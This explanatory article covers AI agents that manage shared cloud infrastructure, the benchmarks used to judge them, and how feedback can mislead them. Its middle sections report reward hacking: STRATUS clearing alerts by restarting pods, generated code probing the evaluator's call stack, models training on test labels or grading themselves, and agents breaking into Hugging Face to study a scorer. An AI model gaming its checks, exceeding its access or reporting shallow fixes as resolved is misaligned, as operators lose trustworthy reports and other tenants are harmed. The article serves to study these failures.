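# Safety of AI agents that manage shared computing infrastructure by performance feedback

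## What are these agents, and what feedback do they act on?

An AI agent that manages computing infrastructure is software that observes a running system, chooses a change, makes it, and uses measurements of the result to choose again. Engineers have long used simple rules that run the same cycle, such as adding servers whenever processors are more than 70% busy. Newer agents can change far more, and they choose their changes differently. A language model can read an error log, guess at the cause and rewrite the settings of a live service, without anyone having specified in advance which log line calls for which repair. Checking the results therefore matters more, because when measurements are misleading, an agent with dozens of possible actions can do much more damage than a rule with one, and may still score well.

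### The system and who shares it

A large online service runs on many machines, usually in containers. A container is a program packaged with the libraries it needs. It has its own files and settings but shares its machine's processors, memory, disks and network with the other containers there. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, takes a description of what an operator wants (for example, twenty copies of the checkout program with two processor cores each) and works to make the cluster match it. The control plane is the set of programs that store this description, choose a machine for each container and replace containers that fail. An agent with broad rights over the control plane can change services unrelated to its task. If it overloads the control plane, engineers also lose the tool they would normally use to fix the problem.

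The services, teams and customers that share such a system are its tenants, and they are often strangers to each other. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the games company EA and the retailer Home Depot as examples of tenants of the big cloud providers. It notes that the providers offer tenants a thin management layer and reveal little of what lies beneath. So an agent that works for one tenant generally cannot see how its changes affect others on the same hardware. Within one company, an agent could in principle see other teams' measurements, but only if somebody connects it to them.

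The agent sees telemetry, which consists of metrics (numbers sampled over time, such as memory in use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of one request through all the services that handled it). Alerting rules send an alert when these data meet a set condition. Alerts are hard to interpret on a busy shared system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that do site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping live services available), introduced several faults at once in three test applications. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alerts matched more than one of the faults active at the time.

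Operators usually define the performance they expect of a service as a service-level objective, for example that 99.9% of requests in a month get an answer within 200 milliseconds. A service that receives ten million requests a month can meet this objective with ten thousand slow or failed requests, regardless of which users they affect. The objective also covers only one service, so a change can keep that service well within its objective while making another service on the same infrastructure miss its own.

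### One turn of the loop

In SRE-Marathon, the agent manages a live application, such as an online shop made of 20 services, while a separate program injects about 60 faults in an hour. Some of these are bad code changes that passed the usual tests. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. A timer calls it every 120 seconds, and it has 110 seconds to work. Each call starts a fresh process, which receives the full alert history and any notes the agent left in its workspace. The agent can query metrics, logs, traces and source code. It can then restart a service, run more copies of it, return it to an earlier version, change a setting, or write and deploy a patch.

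The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so the agent has roughly two to six turns to notice the fault, find it, fix it and check whether the fix held. Tian and colleagues report that agents often located a fault but almost never finished the repair in time.

After each run, the benchmark's designers score it against a hidden record of the faults they injected. Operators of real services have no such record, and people usually judge the agent by the same telemetry that guides it. An error in that telemetry therefore misleads both the agent and the people judging it.

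### Three uses of a result

A language-model agent typically uses feedback within a single task. It issues a command, reads the result and tries again, without any change to the model itself. Yang and colleagues built four prototypes of this type, on models of the GPT-4 generation, and had them create, modify and inspect virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the prototypes that wrote code or commands failed, it was mostly because they gave a resource the wrong attributes or put commands in an invalid order. On repeated trials they could sometimes retrieve the error log and correct the mistake. The success rates are now out of date, but this type of feedback is still typical, and it is limited because an error log shows whether a command ran but not whether the command improved the system. The prototype that clicked through the web portal had even less useful feedback, since on-screen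 errors are harder to interpret than return codes. Yang and colleagues found that after an early wrong step it often got stuck in a loop of failures.

A learned controller uses feedback differently, because each result changes how it will act from then on. Its policy is a function from measurements to actions. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the controller receives a numerical reward after each action, and an update rule adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely in similar conditions. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier research of this kind, including work by Jay and colleagues (2018) on congestion control, which determines how fast a sender pushes data into a network, and by Mao and colleagues (2019) on scheduling data-processing jobs. Some controllers learn in a simulator and then run with the policy frozen. Others keep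 learning in production, including those that Microsoft researchers designed, with safeguards, for individual Azure servers. A controller that learns in production tests actions on real users' requests, because it has to try an action to find out whether it is good.

The remaining use is automated search for better infrastructure code. Here a program generates many versions of an algorithm, scores each one, and keeps those that score well. Cheng and colleagues call the method AI-Driven Research for Systems and break it into five parts:

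1. A prompt generator assembles the problem statement, any relevant code, and a selection of earlier attempts with their scores.
2. One or more language models write a new version or edit an old one.
3. An evaluator runs the new version against a fixed set of recorded workloads and gives it a score, sometimes with written comments from a model.
4. A store keeps the code, its output and its score.
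5. A selector picks which stored attempts go into the next prompt.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works this way, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of the same idea. Both keep a varied population of good programs as well as the current best, so the search is less likely to settle early on a mediocre approach. The evaluator usually runs a simulator instead of the real system, partly for speed and partly because a real system's code is often too long for a language model to take in at once.

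One of their examples, run in the summer of 2025, concerns spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any moment. Each time a job loses a machine, it has to spend time setting up a replacement. The task is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. The best published rule, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with an even pace and takes any machine on offer when the job is behind. It works badly when spot machines come and go quickly, because the job then spends its time on setup. In 400 rounds, which took five hours and cost less than $20, OpenEvolve produced a rule that tracks how stable the supply has been recently. The new rule waits if supply is unstable and there is time to spare, and pays for ordinary machines when time runs short. It raised average savings by 7% over Uniform Progress, and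 by up to 16.7% on individual workloads, while meeting every deadline.

The search used only a 30% sample of the workloads, to avoid tuning the rule to particular cases, but the final figure comes from the full set, which seems to include the sample. *Let the Barbarians In*, a follow-up by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), gave three search programs 100 rounds each on ten tasks and repeated every run three times. On the same spot-instance problem, where a lower score is better, the human rule, Uniform Progress, scored 101.68. OpenEvolve did worse, averaging 112.7 with one language model and 107.4 with another, while a rival program called GEPA did better, averaging 99.13 and 95.69. On a different task, cutting the cost of moving data between clouds, no program's average beat the published human design. The method can find better algorithms, but whether it does depends a good deal on the search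 program and the number of rounds.

Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits this method unusually well because solutions to performance problems can be verified reliably by running the code on representative workloads and measuring the results. This seems right for the quantity measured, on the workloads chosen. It is easy to check whether a load balancer handed out all its tasks, but it is much less clear that the argument covers quantities nobody thought to measure. In a version of the spot-instance task that spans several cloud regions, some early candidates cut costs aggressively and then failed because they could not make up the accumulated delay before the deadline. The evaluator rejected them because its designers had made deadlines a hard condition. Without that condition, the same candidates might well have ranked near the top. The single-region simulator runs one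 job on one machine, so a rule that made things worse for other customers would lose no points for it. The follow-up paper acknowledges a version of this point, saying that generated solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators".

### Products in 2026

Most agents now on general sale are based on language models. Microsoft announced the general release of Azure SRE Agent on 10 March 2026 (Jain, 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*). Customers choose whether it only recommends repairs or also carries them out automatically within set limits. Microsoft says its own use covers more than 1,300 agents and more than 35,000 mitigated incidents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026). That agent starts an investigation when an alert arrives, and AWS says preview customers reported up to 75% shorter resolution times.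 These are vendors' figures, and neither announcement gives the number of incidents that an agent prolonged or caused.

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a July walkthrough from AWS in which an alarm triggers a notification, and a small program signs it and passes it to an agent. The agent reads firewall logs, routing tables and the record of recent changes to work out why traffic has stopped, then presents a plan for people to review. AWS's FinOps Agent has even less control over infrastructure. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) reports that it investigates cloud spending and recommends savings, but in its public preview does not change any infrastructure itself.

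Vendors are extending these agents' reach. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* listing includes an announcement from the Ignite 2026 conference that the agent now has its own identity in the customer's access system, works with other teams' agents and investigates problems across Amazon's and Google's clouds. At its re:Invent conference in December, AWS introduced Ops Agent as the successor to DevOps Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that Ops Agent can review changes before they reach production and help resolve incidents, with networking and cost functions still in preview.

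These products also make it harder to distinguish retrying within a task from learning. AWS advertises "learned skills" that DevOps Agent builds from the way a team resolves its incidents, and Microsoft describes a knowledge base that grows with every interaction. Even if the underlying model stays fixed, a wrong conclusion from one incident can carry over into the next.

### When the score and the purpose part ways

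Every one of these loops needs a number, or at least a verdict, to stand in for what the operator wants. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in that role. SRE-Marathon has a carefully built one for harm to users. Let e(t) be the fraction of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) the rate at which requests arrive at the application's front door. Service degradation is then

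D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} · q(t) dt,

which is roughly the number of requests that went badly. Tian and colleagues divide it by the value from an identical run in which no agent acts, so anything above 100% means that the agent made matters worse. It is a sensible measure and it still leaves gaps. A request that takes 2.4 seconds counts as healthy, and so does a wrong price that arrives promptly with no error code. For this reason among others, it matters that the benchmark also checks separately whether each fault is gone.

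The evaluator is whatever decides from such measurements whether a change was an improvement, such as a test program, a second model, or an engineer looking at a dashboard. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the purpose that the score stands for. It does not require intent to cheat, because a search that keeps the best-scoring code will keep a trick as readily as a real advance if the evaluator cannot tell them apart. A side effect is a change that the task did not call for and that the score may not register. The two can occur together, but reward hacking makes the score wrong about what it is supposed to track, while a side effect can do harm outside what the score covers even when the score is accurate.

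In an invented example, a company has a cluster of 100 machines. A web service runs on 60 of them, and another team's nightly job, which prepares invoices, needs 30 from two until five in the morning. The company keeps the last ten empty so they can take over work when other machines fail. It puts an agent in charge of cutting the bill. The agent earns one point for each machine it clears and hands back to the provider, as long as the web service's median latency stays under 200 milliseconds. Otherwise it scores zero. The score does not take into account the nightly job or the spare capacity.

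At two in the afternoon, forty machines look idle. The agent frees all of them, the median response time stays at 120 milliseconds, and the score is 40. The measurement is accurate, but the invoicing job will have nowhere to run twelve hours later, which is a side effect. Now suppose the agent also cuts the web service from 60 machines to 45. The median rises to 185 milliseconds, still within the limit, and the score climbs to 55. But a median describes only the middle request, so nearly half of all requests could be taking ten seconds. The company chose the median to stand for "customers get quick answers", and many customers no longer get them. This is closer to reward hacking, though the boundary is not sharp.

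The feedback here has two separate faults. Feedback is narrow when it omits some of the people or quantities a change affects, and slow when the relevant measurement exists but arrives after the decision. A fair way to tell them apart is to ask whether waiting would give the agent the missing information. The missing invoices would never show up in the web service's median, even if the company watched it for a year, so that feedback is narrow. If the company adds the nightly job's completion to the score, that fixes the omission, but the feedback is still slow because the result comes in at five in the morning, fifteen hours after the agent was rewarded for freeing the machines.

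A learned controller can give too little weight to a delayed result even when that result reaches it. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below one. If the controller acts once a minute and γ is 0.99, a penalty that arrives twelve hours later has a weight of 0.99⁷²⁰, or about 0.0007. The controller would give up one machine's worth of reward now only to avoid a penalty about 1,400 times as large. Designers can choose a γ closer to one, but then it becomes harder to work out which of several hundred intervening actions caused the penalty.

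A lack of spare capacity does no harm until machines fail, which may take months, so an agent that learned only from outages would learn very late. The company can instead count empty machines at any moment and forbid the agent to go below ten. When feedback is slow, measuring something that tends to precede the harm is often the best available answer. The count is also a proxy, though, because ten empty machines that all depend on one power supply are no help when that supply fails.

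## How do agents raise the metric without improving the system?

An agent guided by measurements keeps changes that raise its score or silence its alerts, but some of these changes don't improve the system. The agent may raise the score by sacrificing something the metric doesn't measure. It may remove the symptom the metric records without fixing the underlying defect. It may also exploit the evaluator by reading, running or altering it. A single change can do more than one of these, but each depends on a different weakness in the set-up.

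### Gaps in the metric

A hypothetical service handles 1,000 requests a second. Of these, 950 finish within 100 milliseconds, and 50 wait three seconds for a slow database. The operator asks an agent to reduce the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. The dashboard calculates this figure from successful requests only. The agent tries several settings and finds that cutting the time limit on database calls to 150 milliseconds lowers the figure from three seconds to under 100 milliseconds, because the 50 slow requests now fail early and drop out of the calculation. The database is still as slow as before, and one request in twenty now returns an error instead of a late answer.

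A limit on the error rate would close this loophole, but with enough attempts the agent might find another, such as returning out-of-date cached results, which arrive quickly and count as successes.

GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices, provide a measured example. In KernelBench, a public benchmark, agents replace standard kernels with custom ones, which are scored on whether their output is correct and how much faster they run in isolation. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents tune kernels against this isolated timing, then put the kernels into the training loops of three neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted a reward hack when the isolated timing improved without a corresponding improvement in training.

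A kernel can lose its speed advantage in a training loop for ordinary reasons, such as other operations pushing its data out of the processor's fast memory. The agent optimised the kernel's speed in isolation because that was what its evaluator timed.

### Clearing the symptom

Alerts detect symptoms, so an agent can clear an alert by removing the symptom without repairing the fault. The best-documented case involves STRATUS, a group of language-model agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in a Kubernetes cluster without human help. In *STRATUS* (2025), Chen, Pan and colleagues tested the system on ITBench, a benchmark that injects faults into a live test cluster and judges a repair mainly by whether the alerts have cleared. Running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved nine of the 18 repair problems.

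When they read through its actions, they found that in eight problems it had relied on restarts. The sequence went roughly like this:

1. The fault injector disturbs a particular pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers.
2. The pod fails and an alert fires.
3. STRATUS restarts the failing pods one by one, for example by deleting them. Kubernetes sees that copies are missing and creates new ones.
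4. The injector no longer recognises the pod it was disturbing, so the fault does not come back.
5. The alerts clear, and ITBench records a success.

Chen and colleagues imply that these eight problems are among the nine that STRATUS solved, because they write that the agent "thus solves the problem" by restarting pods. The published figures cannot confirm this. The paper gives results for each problem on another benchmark but only totals for ITBench, and a group of eight and a group of nine out of 18 problems need not overlap. If the implication is right, only one of the nine successes came from another kind of repair.

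STRATUS seems to have depended heavily on retrying. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem, it solved two of the 18. Most of its score therefore came from retrying until the checks passed, which can reward any change the checks accept, whether or not it fixes the system. The final score also leaves out the mistakes that STRATUS noticed and corrected on a later try. These made up about 44% of its state-changing commands in the eight restart problems, and included pointing a container at a software image whose name the model had made up.

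After STRATUS acted on the ITBench cluster, the injected fault was gone, so the alerts cleared correctly. But the score was a misleading measure of the agent's ability to repair real systems, where a wrong setting or a failing disk is still there after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this.

With the same model, STRATUS did better on AIOpsLab, a similar benchmark, where it solved nine of 13 repair problems. According to Chen and colleagues, it dealt with the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure. In one problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every pod looked healthy, so a check on pods alone would have passed, but STRATUS also sent test requests, and 115 of 117 failed. It then found the wrong file and corrected the service's description in Kubernetes, after which all 120 test requests succeeded. A restart would not have helped, because Kubernetes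 would have recreated the pod from the same faulty description. This suggests that the restarts on ITBench happened more because the benchmark accepted them than because the agent was inherently unable to find causes.

### Reaching the evaluator

An agent can also use the machinery that calculates its score. CloudCast is a task in which a program has to plan cheap routes for copying data between clouds. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, had language models write and rewrite such programs. They scored each program as

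score = 1 / (1 + cost),

where the cost is the dollar total for transferring the data and renting the machines.

Manual inspection of the results revealed that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written code that searched for parts of the evaluator, rather than just planning routes from the information provided. The code looked through the call stack, which is the computer's list of functions still waiting for another function to finish. The evaluator calls the candidate program to test it, so the evaluator's own functions are on that list while the candidate runs. The code searched for functions named "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use what it found to score several possible answers so that it could return the best.

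Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while hacked ones typically scored above 0.015. By the formula, these scores correspond to costs of $99 and just under $66, so the hacked programs appeared to save at least a third. A planner can legitimately compare routes using its own cost model, but this code depended on finding the test's scoring functions in the computer's memory. Those functions would not be there if a company deployed it.

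Sakarvadia and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They responded by discarding every CloudCast result above 0.015. This is a reasonable clean-up, but it would miss a hack that scored 0.012 or one that failed to beat the legitimate programs, and it would discard a real breakthrough that scored above 0.015. The filter also works only because someone had already looked at enough solutions to know roughly how high a legitimate program can score.

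Fault-injection benchmarks have a related weakness. Some create failures for agents to repair by using chaos engineering tools, which engineers use to disrupt a system on purpose and see how it copes. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *SREGym* that the resulting symptoms can sometimes be relieved only by stopping the tool. If the tool runs inside the cluster that the agent manages, and the agent has permission to list and delete programs there, it can find the tool and switch it off. The alerts then clear, but the agent has only shown that it can end the test. In a real outage, there is rarely a single program causing all the symptoms. Deleting the tool isn't necessarily cheating, since an engineer who found an unknown program dropping traffic between two services would probably stop it too. SREGym avoids the problem by creating the underlying fault, such as a wrong network port,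 and checking that it has gone.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports some simpler versions outside infrastructure. In a text-classification task, models trained on the test set's labels. In a task called "certify_model", every model that ran it graded itself on an evaluation it had built. An agent managing a cluster could do the equivalent by raising an alert's threshold or deleting the alerting rule, then reporting that the alert has cleared.

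An agent that changes its evaluator may be repairing a fault, but the same access would let it corrupt the evaluator. Srikanth and colleagues built a system, AIDE², that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps the versions that score best on hidden tests. One of the scoring scripts had a flaw that made it crash if a solution failed a single test case, so partly successful solutions scored zero. The final version of the agent contained a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, which sounds right, but it could also have raised the agent's own score, and AIDE² selected versions by score.

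An agent can also go well outside its task to learn about its scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### How often does it happen?

The kernel experiment measured how often each of four agents hacked across 38 pairs, where a pair is one kernel in one training loop. The simple agent that AIDE² started with hacked on 55% of pairs. The version from step 47 of the rewriting process hacked on 39%, and the final version, from step 85, on 32%. A commercial agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also hacked on 39%.

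In whole pairs, these are 21, 15, 12 and 15 out of 38. The drop from 21 to 12 is fairly large, but the final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three pairs, and 12 out of 38 is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 47%. Even that range assumes the pairs are independent, which is doubtful when the same kernel can appear in more than one training loop. The drop is encouraging, but all the AIDE² versions come from a single run of the rewriting process, and another run might not repeat the result. Nothing in that process aimed to reduce hacking, and Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused the drop.

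Huang and colleagues ran 17 language models once on each of 38 tasks, with a limit of 40 turns or an hour. They prompted the models to produce a result that would pass, without suggesting or forbidding cheating. An evaluator read the full record of each session, aided by automatic checks for actions such as opening a hidden label file or changing the grader. The hacking rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks, where a model might design its own experiment and write up the findings, and 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working product, such as a fast piece of code. All 17 models hacked at least three tasks, and the task explained much more of the variation in hacking than the model did.

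Two studies that both include performance code report rates of 2.9% and 32% to 55%. Much of the difference may come from what they count. Huang and colleagues counted exploits of the evaluation, while Srikanth and colleagues counted speed-ups that did not carry over to real use. A kernel that an agent tuned too narrowly, but without exploiting the evaluation, counts in the second study and probably would not in the first.

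For several reasons, neither rate says how often an agent on a live cluster would do the same:

- An agent that tunes a kernel can run the same test again and again at almost no cost. Attempts on a live service are slower and affect users, so the agent has fewer chances to stumble on a trick.
- Live traffic keeps changing. Code that depends on a particular test, like the CloudCast program, would tend to fail quickly in production.
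- On the other hand, agents on a cluster can have easy shortcuts that a kernel writer lacks. Restarting a pod takes one command and clears many alerts.
- Access varies. In some companies the agent can only read monitoring data, and in others it can edit the alerting rules.
- The experimenters could check the result in a training loop or on hidden data. Operators of live systems usually have no such check, so many hacks there would never enter the count.

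Some of these differences would lower the rate and others would raise it. The laboratory figures still show that hacking is common enough to plan for when an agent sees its score and can try repeatedly, and that the rate depends a good deal on how the task is designed.

### Goodhart's law and the limits of measurement

This general pattern is usually called Goodhart's law. A measure may track a goal closely while people only watch it, then stop tracking it once they use it as a target. For example, alerts are a fair guide to a cluster's health when engineers respond by looking for causes, but become less reliable when an agent's aim is to have no alerts. The law does not predict when this will happen or how much damage it will do.

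Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to turn it into a theorem. Their starting point is a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom from 1991, that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In the AI version, a job has N separate qualities, q₁ to q_N, and the operator values them at

W = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_N q_N,

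with every weight wᵢ above zero. The agent has a limited budget of effort, such as computing steps, to divide among them. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The evaluator measures only K of the qualities, where K is smaller than N. The agent then behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluator measures it, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluator does not.

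Here rᵢ is the weight of the quality in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the score, rather than the operator's real purpose, drives the agent's behaviour.

The proof compares the agent's weights with the operator's. At the ideal division of effort, an extra step would add the same value to W wherever the agent spent it. The ratio of the agent's weight to the operator's is 1 − λ for unmeasured qualities and higher for every measured one. The agent therefore gains by moving effort from unmeasured qualities to measured ones, until diminishing returns cancel the gain. Because the budget is fixed, the measured qualities improve while the unmeasured ones get worse, and W ends up below its maximum.

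The theorem guarantees a loss, but the loss may be small. Suppose the operator values service speed and a correct diagnosis equally, but the evaluator measures only speed, and all the weights w and r equal 1. The agent has 100 minutes, and each quality equals the square root of the minutes spent on it. The operator would want 50 minutes spent on each. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 minutes on speed and 20 on the diagnosis, which puts W about 5% below its value under the even split. With λ at 0.9, the agent spends 99 minutes on speed and 1 on the diagnosis, and W is about 23% below that value.

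Some of the assumptions are easy to accept, since resources are finite and no company measures everything it cares about. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that λ is above zero. If the agent fully shared the operator's purpose, λ would be zero and the distortion would vanish, however little the evaluator measured. Wang and Huang treat λ as a property of behaviour that researchers could estimate by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. That seems a sensible definition, but it makes the size of the problem an empirical question.

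Wang and Huang's claim that any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the job must cause distortion is too strong. If the score were a single number equal to W, the operator's true objective, maximising it would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang answer a related objection by saying that a single score controls only one direction of improvement and leaves every other direction free, but that does no harm if the one direction is right. Their proof depends on some qualities carrying no weight in the score. In practice nobody can measure W directly, so distortion remains a problem, but an end-to-end measure, such as whether customers' orders arrive complete and correct, can cover many internal qualities at once.

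The model also treats the qualities as separate. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a measured quality may improve an unmeasured one, which reduces the distortion but removes it only if the two move together perfectly. This could help a lot on a cluster. In AIOpsLab, the fix for the wrong program file made test requests succeed and removed the defect in the same step. On the restart problems in ITBench, however, the measured result did not reflect the quality of the repair.

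They go on to argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so with T tools there are at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If half of all pairs interact, ten tools bring about 33 qualities and 100 tools bring 2,575. An evaluation team that checks three qualities per tool would cover about 92% of the total in the first case and 12% in the second. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes steadily more severe.

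The fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the conclusion about severity also depends on how heavily the score weights the few qualities it measures. In the square-root example with λ at 0.5, suppose the job has 100 equally valuable qualities and the evaluator measures one. If that quality has the same weight in the score as before, the loss in W is only about 0.5%, less than when the evaluator measured one quality out of two, because the agent spends a little too much effort on one quality and divides the rest sensibly. If the measured quality instead carries the whole weight of the score, with r equal to 100, the loss is about 80%. An agent whose only instruction is to cut the cloud bill is probably closer to the second case.

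The theorem covers neglect within a fixed evaluation, but not an agent that tampers with its evaluator. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from weakening the evaluation than from doing the work, so a more capable agent could produce worse results. They acknowledge that they have not proved this, and they leave experiments on the whole framework to later research. They also predict that the same model, given more tools, should do worse on qualities the evaluator ignores, which would be fairly easy to test on a cluster.

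### Cheating or a shallow fix?

Reward hacking, as defined earlier, does not require intent, but intent still matters for how an operator responds. If an agent looked for a way around its evaluator, better checks alone may not be enough, and the operator should reconsider what the agent can access. If the agent tried to fix the problem but its repair was too shallow, more checks or a follow-up by an engineer may be enough.

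Chen and colleagues write that STRATUS "exploits" the fact that ITBench's faults do not survive a restart. But the agent could behave this way without knowing anything about the injector. Restarting a failing program is a standard first response in operations, and they note that engineers can often restore a service without knowing the cause, and commonly work it out afterwards. This and the deeper repairs on AIOpsLab make a shallow fix more likely than deliberate exploitation. The CloudCast code is harder to excuse. A program that plans data transfers has no need to search the call stack for functions named "eval" and "runner", and it is difficult to think of an honest reason for doing so.

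Access logs are therefore some of the best evidence available. They can show whether an agent opened the scoring code, the alert definitions or the test data when the repair did not require it. They are not always conclusive, because an agent investigating a false alarm has good reason to read the alert's definition.

A more direct test is to change the evaluation and see what the agent does. ITBench's designers could make the fault persist by writing it into the service's description, so that every new pod has it too. An agent that restarts the pod, sees the fault return and then looks for the cause was using the restart as a reasonable first try. If it deletes the alerting rule instead, it becomes much less plausible that it was trying to fix the fault. Experimenters could also leave the fault alone and remove the flaw in the scorer. An agent that was working on the fault should then behave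 much as before.

An agent's written reasoning can help show when it starts to exploit the evaluation, but a model may exploit a scorer without writing down why. Huang and colleagues examined 57 sessions in which a model had hacked, and in 51 they could identify the first step that showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. They linked 27 of these steps to something the model had come across, such as exposed labels or a lenient scoring rule, and 24 to its recorded reasoning. Half of the first signs appeared more than 71% of the way through the session. This timing is consistent with a model trying the task properly and exploiting the scorer when it runs short of options, but does not prove it.

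The kernel study cannot separate the two, because it measures whether a speed-up survives and not how the agent came to write the kernel. Operators of live systems often have the same problem, since a restart looks the same in the logs whatever led to it. The agent's report may then be the most useful thing to check. An engineer who reads that the agent restarted three pods and did not find the cause knows to keep looking, but one who reads that the incident is resolved will probably move on.

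## How can a change that helps one service harm others?

An agent can improve one service without tampering with its evaluator and still make another tenant's service worse. This is called interference, where a change to one tenant, or to one group in a test, affects others through shared resources. Checks that catch reward hacking don't help much, because the agent's score may be accurate for the service it covers. Interference can also distort the experiments engineers use to decide whether a change is safe, sometimes so badly that harm to one group looks like a benefit to the other.

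### Shared processors, memory and spare machines

Containers on one machine take turns on the same processor cores. When the other containers are using little processor time, a container can often use more than its guaranteed share, and its owner may come to depend on the surplus without knowing it. Suppose two services share a machine with 16 cores, each guaranteed eight. The first has been using 11 because the second needed only four. An agent managing the second service then gives it more worker threads, and it starts using all eight of its cores. The agent has made its own service faster and stayed within its allocation, but the first service has dropped from 11 cores to eight.

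Caches are harder to divide. A processor's cache is a small, fast store for recently used data, and the cores on a chip usually share the largest part of it. If an agent speeds up a reporting job by running more of it in parallel, the job's data can push another program's data out of the cache. That program then has to fetch its data from main memory, which takes several times as long. Both programs also compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from main memory. The slowed program's processor use may even go up, because operating systems normally count a core that is waiting for memory as busy. An autoscaler, a controller that adds copies of a service when load rises, could respond by starting more copies, which would compete for the same bandwidth.

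A conflict over spare capacity stays hidden until something fails. In the 100-machine example, the agent gave the spare machines away, but the same shortage can occur when two services rely on the same spares. Suppose each service needs eight of the same ten spare machines if its own machines lose power. Each team's recovery test passes because the teams test on different days. If one power failure hits both services, they need 16 machines and have ten.

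In all of these cases, the loss shows up in another service's data. A score built only from service A's measurements is the same for any two changes that affect A equally, even if one of them halves the speed of service B. A longer test of A alone would not help. B's metrics do get worse, but B's team may have no record of the change to A, and B's speed varies for many other reasons. To trace a slowdown in B to a change in A, someone has to measure B with and without the change, under otherwise similar conditions.

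### A gain that disappears when everyone gets it

Engineers usually make this kind of comparison with a randomised test, or A/B test. They give the new version to a random part of the traffic (the treatment group) and compare it with the rest (the control group). Anything that affects both groups alike, such as a busy evening, cancels out. The method becomes unreliable when the groups affect each other.

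Ten users share a network link that carries 100 units of traffic and divides its capacity equally among connections. With one connection each, everyone gets 10 units. If five of them open two connections each, the link carries 15 connections at about 6.7 units each, so those five users get 13.3 units and the other five get 6.7. In a randomised test comparing these two groups, a second connection would appear to double a user's speed. But if all ten users open two, there are 20 connections at 5 units each, and everyone gets 10 units, as before.

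Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse here. Let p be the fraction of users in the treatment group, μ_T(p) the average result for treated users, and μ_C(p) the average for the control group. With half the users treated:

- The effect that the test measures is μ_T(p) − μ_C(p) = 13.3 − 6.7, a gain of about 6.7 units.
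- The total effect of giving the change to everyone is μ_T(1) − μ_C(0) = 10 − 10 = 0.
- The spillover onto the control group is μ_C(p) − μ_C(0) = 6.7 − 10, a loss of 3.3 units.

People run the test to learn the change's total effect, but it is not a reliable guide when users' results depend on how many others have the change, as they do on a congested link.

Repeating the test doesn't expose the error, because a treated user gets twice as much as an untreated one whether one user in ten has the change or nine do. Once everyone has two connections, a test of three would show a 50% gain, and once everyone has three, a test of four would show a 33% gain. An agent that adopts whatever wins could keep adding connections for a long time, measuring an improvement at each step, while the link still carried only 100 units.

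Spang and colleagues ran the experiment in a laboratory with ten applications sharing a 10 Gb/s link. Across eleven tests, the number of applications using two connections instead of one ranged from zero to ten. Applications with two connections got twice the throughput (data delivered per second) of those with one, and the groups did not differ in retransmissions (data sent again after losses). But when all ten used two connections, throughput was the same as when all used one, and the percentage of retransmitted data was three times as high. No single test would have revealed either result. When nine applications used two connections, the remaining one lost 25% of its throughput. If every connection got an equal share, the loss would be about 47%. The 25% figure is also hard to reconcile with a doubling in every test, so the pattern is probably more reliable than the exact sizes.

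The bias can also make a good change look bad. Pacing spaces out a sender's packets instead of releasing them in bursts. In every laboratory test, paced connections got 50% less throughput than unpaced ones, with essentially no reduction in retransmissions. When all connections used pacing, throughput did not drop and retransmissions fell sharply. An agent that relied on the comparison between paced and unpaced connections would have rejected pacing.

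The laboratory also compared Cubic, the default congestion-control algorithm in Linux, with BBR, a newer one from Google. Whichever algorithm only one connection in ten used looked like a huge improvement over the other. When all ten connections used the same algorithm, throughput was the same with either one. An agent could in principle switch a network from Cubic to BBR and back indefinitely, with a successful test before every switch.

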